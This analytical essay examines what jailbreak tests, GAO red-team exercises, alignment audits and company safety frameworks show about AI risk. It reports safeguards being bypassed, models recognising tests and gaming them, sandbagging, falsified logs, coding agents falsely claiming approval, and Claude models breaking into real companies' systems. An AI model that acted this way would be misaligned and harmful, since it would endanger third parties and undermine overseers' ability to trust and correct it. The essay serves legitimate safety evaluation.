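The encouraging trend in the table rests on small numbers. If the first two filters were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the second would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The 100-hour figure comes from one person. The 27-hour average leaves out the time spent by people who failed, so it isn't the average effort per break.

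The most instructive result in the paper is probably in a footnote. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage filter, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is what one would expect if the programme had limited sensitivity. It is not known whether such attackers could also break the final system, and 1,700 hours without a universal break does not show that they couldn't.

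AISI has the broadest record because it attacks systems from several companies. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also reported that its experts needed about 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to break those of another model released six months later.

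A pass-or-fail summary would have recorded two failures and missed this improvement. Still, two models are weak evidence of a trend, and developers have put most of their work into preventing biological misuse, so the improvement may not extend to other areas. Seven hours of an expert's time is also fairly inexpensive. It might deter a casual attacker but would hardly stop a funded group, and the figure will fall if attackers can use AI agents to do the search.

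### The GAO tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released that November, describes two scenarios, a bombing with mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario. In every case, the investigators triggered the chatbot's safeguards, got round them with common techniques, and had a plan in less than 12 hours.

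This positive result refutes the claim that the safeguards on those four products, as they stood that spring, would stop a determined customer from getting such help. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) had already stated that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. Four breaks can't prove that for every system, but they cover the four that most people use.

The tests are weaker evidence of how often an attacker would succeed. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), investigators ran the experiment once on each platform and did not disclose which platform gave which result. If we treat the four runs as independent trials with the same success rate, the lowest rate reasonably compatible with four successes out of four is 47%, which is high enough to worry about. But this estimate applies to GAO's investigators,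 and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance of the sites and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. It judged the information sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, but the plans had mistakes. In *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, Mascaro (2026) mentions roads in the wrong places and high walls that would have hidden the targets from view. Nobody tried to build anything or carry out the plans.

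GAO also did not measure uplift. It says that the information wasn't new, and that the chatbots assembled in hours what would otherwise have taken weeks or months. The method it describes has no comparison group using a search engine, so the time saving is a judgement. The laboratory trials of novices showed that such judgements can be far from what people achieve, although planning is closer to the desk work in which AI helped most.

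Mascaro reports that Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can extract harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify the findings. Mascaro also reports Google's reply that GAO had tested earlier models. Google's point is correct, because breaking one version does not refute a claim about the next. But it doesn't support that claim either, so someone has to attack the new version to test it.

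These results are compatible with Anthropic's clean ones because they concern different subjects. The Constitutional Classifiers are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while GAO asked about ordinary explosives, drones and guns. A filter can be very hard to break on the subjects it covers and do nothing about the rest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses separate evaluations for coverage and for robustness against attack.

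### Testing the ability and the safeguard separately

Harm of this kind requires both that the model has the ability and that the user gets past the safeguard. A test of the finished product doesn't separate these two conditions. If a chatbot gives no useful help with a nerve agent, it may be refusing or it may lack the ability, and the difference matters a great deal once somebody finds a jailbreak.

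Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, therefore want developers to publish two sets of results. The *pre-mitigation* tests use a version of the model that refuses nothing, and show what an attacker could get if every safeguard failed. The *post-mitigation* tests use the version customers get. Together they give four possible outcomes.

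| | Refuses dangerous requests | Often complies with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to offer as a service and to publish the weights | May be safe to deploy, but the developer needs better safeguards before the next, more capable model |
| Dangerous ability found | May be safe as a restricted service, but the developer should not publish the weights | Not fit for any deployment until the safeguards are stronger |

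Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models. They estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions and tested whether the models would answer 39 open questions that a filter had classed as unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 both got 70 to 75% of the multiple-choice questions right, but GPT-4o answered half of the unsafe questions and o1 only 10 to 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered unsafe questions about as rarely as o1 and scored lower on the multiple-choice test, at 55% and 45%. If a multiple-choice score of 60% counts as dangerous, o1 belongs in the bottom left of the table, GPT-4o in the bottom right, and the other two in the top left. Neither test alone would have separated all three groups.

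The placement is sensitive to the chosen limit. If the limit were 80% instead, no model would count as dangerous and both of OpenAI's models would move up a row. Bowen and colleagues say the figures are illustrations, not safety assessments.

Another problem with the left-hand column is that the 39 questions were plain requests, which are much easier for a model to refuse than an attack is to withstand. The same paper acknowledges that post-mitigation tests give only a lower bound on the harm an adversary could cause, since nobody can try every jailbreak, and it recommends separate tests of robustness. A model in the bottom left might well move to the bottom right after a week of serious red-teaming. All four chatbots that GAO tested refused, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the testers still got past the safeguards of all four.

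Bowen and colleagues also consider the objection that, if the purpose of testing is to show that a system is safe, a developer can stop once it has shown either that the model lacks the ability to cause harm or that the safeguard holds. This logic is right, because harm requires both a capable model and a failed safeguard. They reply that testing should also inform longer-term plans. A developer whose present model is harmless will want to know now whether the model's refusals work, because its next model may be capable of harm.

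Developers never show for certain that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that a safeguard will hold. If there is a 10% chance that the model has the ability and a 20% chance that attackers will break the safeguard, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 2%. A developer who tests only the ability or only the safeguard has to assume the worst about the other.

### Whether a release should require a pass

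Many people in the field would say that a red-team pass is necessary but not sufficient for releasing a dangerous model. A pass is not sufficient because it does not guarantee that the safeguard holds. Anthropic's two-stage filter, for example, passed in the bounty programme and then failed against better attackers.

A pass is arguably necessary because red-teamers are a sample of the people who will attack the system later. If a hired team gets through in an afternoon, others will too, and some of them will mean harm. Red-teaming lets the developer learn of the weakness before release, when it is easiest to fix. Company policies often require red-teaming for this reason.

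The requirement is too strong if read strictly. A model that lacks the dangerous ability doesn't need a safeguard, so it can fail a red-team test and still be safe. And if AISI's experience is typical, a rule against releasing any model with a universal jailbreak, however hard to find, would block almost every capable model.

One reply is that a break need not lead to harm. A company that runs its model as a service can watch for suspicious use, close accounts and repair the filter after a break. Suppose it has a 5% chance each day of noticing and stopping a user who is extracting advice on weapons. A project that needs 60 days of help then has less than a 5% chance of finishing unnoticed. Similarly, a safe that resists for 30 minutes is good enough if the guards arrive within 10. On this view, the red team's result is one input among several, and the filter, monitoring and response have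 to be adequate together.

This helps more when the harm takes longer to prepare. A novice trying to make a virus would come back with questions for weeks. GAO's investigators needed less than 12 hours, and at the same rate of detection, a user who needs only one day has a 95% chance of going undetected. Suspending an account also does little if the user can open another, and a repair can't remove an answer that somebody has already saved.

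The defensible version of the rule therefore requires that, before release, breaking the safeguard takes the red team more effort than likely attackers can make before the company notices them. This is harder to check than a pass because, besides a red-team result, it requires estimating how much effort attackers can make and measuring how quickly the company detects them. The rule also can't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't close attackers' accounts or repair a filter. For such a model, only the pre-mitigation result counts.

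## What a clean alignment audit shows

Filters and account bans protect against people who misuse a model, but they help less if the model acts harmfully on its own during ordinary work. Alignment auditors look for signs that it might. A clean audit is one that finds nothing of concern. Developers would like to infer from it that the model is *aligned*, meaning here that it has no hidden harmful aim and rarely causes harm that nobody asked it to cause.

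### Ability and tendency

A single success proves that a model has an ability, but a tendency is a rate over situations, so it has no definite value until someone specifies which situations count. Suppose a model cheats on 40% of tasks that have no honest solution and never cheats on any others. If 5% of an auditor's tasks have no honest solution, the auditor measures a cheating rate of 2%. If none of them do, the measured rate is zero. In real use, where perhaps one task in 1,000 has no honest solution, the rate is 0.04%. All three rates are correct for the same model, each for a different mix of tasks.

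Testers who try harder to elicit an ability get closer to its true level, but auditors who press a model harder to misbehave may produce behaviour that would never occur without the pressure. Similarly, fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model was hiding, but training it on examples of good or bad conduct changes the tendency that auditors want to measure.

A model can fake a good tendency more easily than an ability, because a model with bad aims can behave well for as long as it expects someone to be watching.

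### The four premises

The inference from a clean audit to an aligned model needs four premises:

1. The test situations are representative of those the model will meet in use.
2. The model behaves in them as it would if nobody were watching.
3. The auditors' tools would have found a hidden aim if the model had one.
4. The audited version is the one that the developer deploys.

Suppose that all four premises are true and the audit was clean, but the deployed model is misaligned. The auditors examined that model (premise 4). If it often causes harm in use, it would also have caused harm in the tests, because they resemble real use (premise 1) and the model behaved normally in them (premise 2). If it has a hidden aim that it would act on only in rare circumstances, the tools would have found the aim (premise 3). Either way, the audit would not have been clean. The first case covers only frequent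 harm, because even 1,000 clean scenarios are compatible with a harm rate of up to about 0.3%.

Premise 4 matters because a model's behaviour can change a great deal late in training. OpenAI compared a late training version of its o3 model with the version it released. In a test that gives the model an incentive to falsify logs, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of deliberate underperformance, it rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. An audit of the earlier version would have greatly overestimated how often the released model falsified logs and underestimated how often it deliberately underperformed.

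To check premise 1, auditors need to know what real use looks like, but users' conversations are private. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see them, so the most informative evidence is often available only to the company that built the model. OpenAI uses recent production data to predict, before release, how often a new model will misbehave. These data should represent ordinary use well, but people may use the new model for things they never tried with the old one. Outsiders are beginning to get some access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week project in which the research group's staff will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a good score by a trick).

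### Planted flaws

Researchers can test premise 3 by having one team train a bad behaviour into a model and another team, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, try to find it. The share of planted behaviours that auditors find is an estimate of the audit's sensitivity.

Sheshadri and colleagues summarise a 2025 exercise in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting its reward system and to conceal that aim. Three of four auditing teams found the hidden aim. With so few teams, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and the exercise covered only one kind of flaw. Human auditors also can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer.

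*AuditBench* therefore uses an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. The agent investigates a model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each of their 56 models with each set of tools. They had planted the behaviours by training models either on invented documents describing the behaviour or on conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

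The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule to these success rates, assuming a 20% chance of a flaw before the audit. It also assumes no false alarms, which makes each figure as favourable as possible.

| Auditing tools and models | Runs that identified the behaviour | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only, all models | 35.5% | 13.9% |
| Chat and the best extra tool, all models | 58.0% | 9.5% |
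| Chat and the best extra tool, models trained on documents, weaker training against confession | 86.6% | 3.2% |
| Average over all tools, models trained on conversations, stronger training against confession | 22.2% | 16.3% |

In the best extra tool, a second AI model writes varied openings, and the audited model continues them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. How much a clean audit lowers the probability of a flaw depends heavily on how the flaw arose, which auditors of a real model don't know.

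Repeating the audit helps less than the average detection rate would imply, because repeated searches tend to miss the same flaws. If each search had an independent 35.5% chance of finding any given flaw, three searches would find 73% of flaws. But on one model, the agent with chat alone detected a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs, and three searches at that rate would find it 18% of the time. Changing the tool helped much more. With a second model that describes the first one's internal activity in words, the agent found the bias in 14 of 16 runs.

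However, more tools are not always better. When the agent also had summaries of ready-made test conversations, its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%, partly because it followed up ideas from the summaries and explored less on its own. The agent never used a simpler version of the text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A list of the auditors' tools is therefore weak evidence of what they would have found.

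Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internals, while a tendency that emerges over long training may be more diffuse. The agent is also told that there is a flaw and gets ten guesses at it. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may have raised the averages.

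Other differences could make natural flaws easier to find in a real audit than planted ones are in the benchmark. The models in *AuditBench* were trained not to confess, and ordinary training might never produce such resistance. A real auditor doesn't have to name the exact behaviour, since noticing something odd is enough to prompt a longer investigation. Developers can also use much stronger auditors than Haiku 4.5 and give them more time. It isn't clear whether these differences outweigh the ones that make planted flaws easier to find, so the success rates are better for comparing tools than for estimating how many natural flaws an audit would miss. Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted flaw, so the benchmark can't measure how often auditors would raise a false alarm.

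### Evaluation awareness

Premise 2 is in doubt if a model has *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell that someone is testing it. The simplest way to measure this is to count how often the model's written reasoning mentions being tested. OpenAI did this for o3 during a period of capabilities training, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests that o3's reasoning identified as alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, while the share for capability tests stayed at zero.

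In samples of real use, OpenAI looked for a broader category, any reasoning about grading or oversight that lay outside the task. It confirmed such reasoning in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies and 0.01% of internal coding conversations. The models and measures differ, but the size of the gap suggests that many alignment tests don't look like ordinary use.

Evaluation awareness has also spread quickly. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Some models can even identify which test they are taking. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

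A model's written reasoning may not show everything the model is aware of. OpenAI found that reasoning about oversight in its log test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the late training version of o3 and the released one. It could not yet tell whether the model had developed better motives or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

Anthropic therefore also examines the model's internal activity. An investigator reviews each audit transcript with interpretability tools, which translate that activity into something readable, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The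 article's main criticism is that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

That omission makes the 43% hard to use. Suppose 1,000 audit transcripts are all clean, and a cautious reader ignores the 430 in which awareness shaped a choice. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the misbehaviour rate rises only from 0.3% to about 0.5%. This is reassuring if the remaining 570 scenarios are otherwise similar to the 430. But if the model mainly recognises the most tempting scenarios as tests, the remaining ones provide little evidence about how it responds to temptation.

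Researchers can learn more by changing whether the model represents its situation as a test. According to the Longterm Wiki, when Anthropic suppressed an internal signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that distinguishes tests from conversations, the model mentioned a test in between 0 and 40% of cases, down from about 80%. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The original 0% was therefore too low, though misaligned behaviour remained uncommon with the signal suppressed. Interfering with a model's internals can also disturb it in other ways, so the new figures are only a rough guide to how it would behave unobserved.

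Prompts can have a large effect too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two models in an artificial environment that tempted them to take a shortcut. When the prompt included a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment was tentative and took a couple of days.

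In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models at OpenAI and found that only stating that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but specifying what the evaluation was testing made a large one. Correct information improved the models' performance and incorrect information worsened it. These findings are compatible with the Fable experiment, because the line in that experiment also indicated what the benchmark was measuring.

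Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations, and that the gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what a test was for. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either less safe or safer than it is.

Apollo Research and OpenAI studied the same dependence by training two copies of a late version of o3 to hold opposite beliefs about what their grader rewarded. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (2026) reports in *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* that both copies had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file and then faced a task that required editing it. The copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying, broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model like this could pass an honesty audit because it expects the auditors to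 reward honesty.

More realistic tests would help with many of these problems, but perhaps not all. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) discusses a model with hidden aims that treats every situation as a possible test and acts on its aims only when it is sure the situation is real. Such a model could pass a realistic test without ever recognising it as one. Nobody has rigorously measured whether models can become sure that a situation is real.

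OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses evaluation awareness when it covers fixed tests for known risks. It also describes two other approaches, adversarial auditing and monitoring during training and deployment, and explains the limits of each. Monitoring real use avoids the question of whether a test resembles deployment, but it can reveal a harmful tendency only after the model has acted on it.

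### The four Anthropic incidents

Models can also mistake the real world for a test. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

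In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's machine. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The models ran without the filters that Anthropic adds to released versions, as is usual in such tests.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the most concern. It registered an email account and published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

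Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) largely accepted that explanation. After testing the explanation in several ways, Anthropic wrote in its September assessment that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on the basis of what Claude said it believed.

When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled such evidence as real in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time with or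 without the added signs.

When an unambiguous message said that the target was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never completed the upload by the original route in any replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do it. So the model was not simply indifferent to real harm, but the misleading prompt was not solely to blame either. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing and that it had acted recklessly. Anthropic found no aim beyond the assigned task and no attempt by the model to hide its actions.

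If the network had been closed as intended, an auditor might have excused the same transcript because the model thought nothing was real. That excuse holds only if the model can tell real situations from simulated ones and will act on the difference, which Mythos 5 did not do reliably. Bad behaviour in a scenario that a model calls fake is therefore still evidence about what it might do in the real world.

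A model's belief that it was in a simulation doesn't explain all the incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's replays.

Anthropic had reported milder forms of both faults, but its pre-release audits gave no warning of anything this severe. Premise 1 failed most clearly, because Anthropic had never tested with a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Its tools were also fallible, since a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

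Anthropic has since built a test with a misconfigured exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The two newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so it is difficult to say what they would do in a real network. The released system also has protections that were absent during the incidents, and Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

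### Bad behaviour in contrived scenarios

People also make the opposite error and treat an alarming transcript as proof that a model is misaligned. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on AI scheming needs to avoid the mistakes made by researchers who tried to teach language to apes in the 1970s. Those researchers read too many human traits into the animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing.

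Some tests are open to this criticism. In OpenAI's log test, the instructions strongly push the model to pursue a given goal, so the 95.2% rate in the late training version of o3 mainly shows what it did under that push. Auditors can even induce false confessions. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often confessed to misalignment they did not have.

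A control condition makes such a test more informative. OpenAI tests for deliberate underperformance by telling the model, without giving it a goal, that a score above a certain mark will block its deployment. In the control version, a score *below* the mark will block it. During o3's training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the version that gave the model a reason to underperform. Because the artificial setting was otherwise the same in both versions, researchers can attribute the increase to the incentive.

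The criticism applies mainly to claims about a model's motives or how common its bad behaviour is. Showing that a model can behave badly takes less evidence. One clear case of a model deceiving its user disproves the claim that it never does, even if the scenario was artificial. Contrived scenarios are also sometimes the only safe way to test a model, because giving it a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe would risk one.

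Whether the behaviour is enough for concern depends on how often similar situations will arise and how much harm would follow. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of runs of a scenario that arises in one in 100,000 sessions. At 100 million sessions a day, that is 300 cases a day. This might be tolerable if the model falsely claims to have finished a task, but not if it attacks a real company. Concern is also more justified if the behaviour persists when auditors remove the pressure and vary the details.

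Evidence from real use can show whether a scenario was too artificial. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of overselling success and of evading monitoring each occurred in about 2% of sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. Such behaviour clearly occurs outside contrived scenarios, though it falls well short of a plot against the developer.

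Developers can also build their scenarios from real failures. After incidents with a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into tests. OpenAI found that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. Anthropic's new exercise has a similar origin, but the company thinks its tests probably still have other gaps.

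## What company safety frameworks commit developers to

Developers have to act on test results that prove neither danger nor safety, and the largest developers have published rules for doing so. These *safety frameworks* set out how a company tests for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. They began as voluntary policies, though OpenAI (2026) has added a separate document on how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

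### Permission and prohibition

A sign at a lake might read "swimming permitted if a lifeguard is on duty" or "swimming permitted only if a lifeguard is on duty". The "if" sign makes a lifeguard sufficient for permission and leaves open whether people may swim when no lifeguard is on duty. The "only if" sign makes a lifeguard necessary, but another rule may still forbid swimming when one is on duty, such as during a thunderstorm. Both signs cover only when swimming is permitted, so following either one doesn't guarantee a swimmer's safety.

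Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gave two sufficient conditions for deploying a model. The first was that the model's abilities were far enough below the capability thresholds. The second, for a model that had crossed a threshold, was that Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and had confirmed that the model was far enough from the next set of thresholds, so safeguards alone were not enough. Other clauses brought the policy close to "if and only if" by requiring Anthropic to restrict deployment and further training when it could establish neither condition, unless it found interim measures that gave the same assurance.

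To show that a model was far from a threshold, Anthropic had to map the likely threats, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not bring those skills out, and forecast how later training and elicitation would change the results. These requirements match four of the five premises of the inability argument. None of them specifically covered sandbagging, although Anthropic did have to check that the results reflected the model's abilities and not a fault in the test.

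Red-teaming was only one of seven criteria that a deployed model's safeguards had to meet. The policy did not specify a number of hours or a pass mark for red-teaming, because a sensible pass mark depends on how quickly the company can detect and respond to jailbreaks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes adequate safeguards necessary but not sufficient for deploying a model at the High level. Such a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. Adequate safeguards don't guarantee deployment, because an internal Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even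 during development. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The meaning of "sufficiently" in this policy depends on how much risk is acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High standard very vague and remarks that sufficiently minimizing the risk sounds necessary and sufficient at any level of capability. This criticism is fair, although OpenAI does have to write a report on how the harm could come about, what protects against each route, how well the protection works and how much risk remains. The report makes the decision easier to examine, but the Safety Advisory Group still has to decide how much risk to accept.

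Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses two kinds of threshold. At a *Critical Capability Level* (CCL), a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A *Tracked Capability Level* (TCL), which Google added in April 2026, marks a risk of significant but less than severe harm. CCLs cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research, while TCLs cover only these weapons and a model's stealth and situational awareness.

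If a model reaches a misuse CCL, Google accepts the remaining risk when two conditions hold. The deployment mitigations must have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and the security of the weights must be adequate. Reaching the recommended security level meets the security condition but is not strictly necessary. Google can also meet it by judging that the existing security is adequate (for example, because it matches that of similar models elsewhere) or that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

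| Policy | Rule | Logical form |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | May deploy a model that is far from the thresholds, or one that has the required safeguards and is far from the next thresholds | Permitted if F, or if both S and N |
| OpenAI, High level | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | Deployment only if M |
| OpenAI, Critical level | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and controls | Development only if C |
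| Google DeepMind, misuse CCL | Risk is acceptable if deployment mitigations and security are both adequate | Accepted if both D and E |

For the stealth TCL, Google can accept the risk either because mitigations have reduced it or, unusually, because the model is very unlikely to have the relevant harmful tendencies. An alignment audit that found no such tendencies could therefore support a decision to go ahead without extra mitigations, if Google were confident in the audit.

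### From fixed tests to arguments

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The original 2023 version relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is sufficiently far from each threshold. It said that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

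This reversed the default. With fixed tests, the company upgrades its safeguards only if a test comes out positive, whereas with an affirmative case it upgrades unless it can show that it doesn't need to. A low score on a badly chosen test should therefore no longer be enough to avoid an upgrade. However, outsiders can check a score against a fixed mark much more easily than they can check whether a case is convincing. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was convincing.

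Anthropic had also struggled to follow the more exact rules. According to a review of the policy's first year on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), one round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one field were not designed to establish the required safety buffer, a sixfold increase in effective computing power. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then dropped the sixfold figure because the science of evaluation could not yet support confident predictions about how large a buffer should be.

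The 2024 revision also turned one threshold into a checkpoint. Originally, a test showing that a model could survive and copy itself without human help would have been sufficient to require stronger safeguards. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify them, so reaching the checkpoint would instead prompt more tests and faster preparation.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* more fundamentally in version 3.0, released in February 2026. The latest revision, version 3.4 (2026), took effect in July. Anthropic now describes what a developer should be able to give a "strong argument" for, instead of listing in advance the safeguards that future models will need. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

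For the threshold covering known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Its recommendation to the industry is instead based on outcomes. A developer should make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

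In this scheme, a test result is one piece of evidence in an argument. That fits what tests can show, but someone still has to judge the argument. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what makes a good argument, and it would prefer outside bodies to decide.

### The threshold for automated research

Version 3.4 defines one threshold precisely enough to write out in symbols. It concerns the automation of AI research, and Anthropic considers it crossed if R holds, or if A and B both hold:

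- **R:** Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- **A:** Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
- **B:** It is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause of this doubling, so that progress will probably accelerate further if the trend continues.

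To show that a model is below the threshold, Anthropic has to show that R is false and that at least one of A and B is false. Its findings that Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could not substitute for its research staff concern only R. They don't establish whether A or B is false, because a model might double the pace of research while people still do part of the work.

The standard of proof also differs between the parts. B requires only that the explanation be plausible, so Anthropic can't avoid the threshold by arguing that nobody has proved what caused the speed-up. A is harder to meet. If progress normally amounts to a ninefold increase in effective computing power per year, doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one, an 81-fold increase.

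In July 2026 Anthropic settled a case that had caused confusion about its threshold for the start of dramatic self-improvement. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a third of its former rate without AI tools, but the tools keep it at that former rate. AI has then tripled the pace of research compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic doesn't count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might well continue at the same speed instead of accelerating. It admits that the threshold has been difficult to define.

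The earlier policy also had a lower threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the earlier policy, and version 3.4 has no threshold for automating entry-level research. This looks like moving the threshold as the models approached it. In Anthropic's favour, it had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for its strongest models whether or not they crossed the threshold. The new policy also has a threshold for misaligned models in sensitive positions, which a model can reach as soon as serious sabotage is plausible.

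### What crossing a threshold now requires

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework required the company to give any model that crossed a threshold specified protections or not release it. Version 3.4 is looser. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining which thresholds it thinks its models have crossed, how much risk remains and why the benefits justify that risk. If a model crosses the automated-research threshold, an outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic has also removed so much from the public version of the report that an outside safety researcher couldn't properly assess it.

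Anthropic commits to delaying a model of that kind in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, it must delay until it matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction. Neither commitment applies when a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

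Anthropic defends this as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. But every developer can reason the same way. If all of them wait for strong evidence about the others, none has to stop, even when they agree that the risk is too high. Anthropic's policy does at least require it to say when it considers the absolute risk high. The company's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve any decision to proceed that depends heavily on comparisons with competitors.

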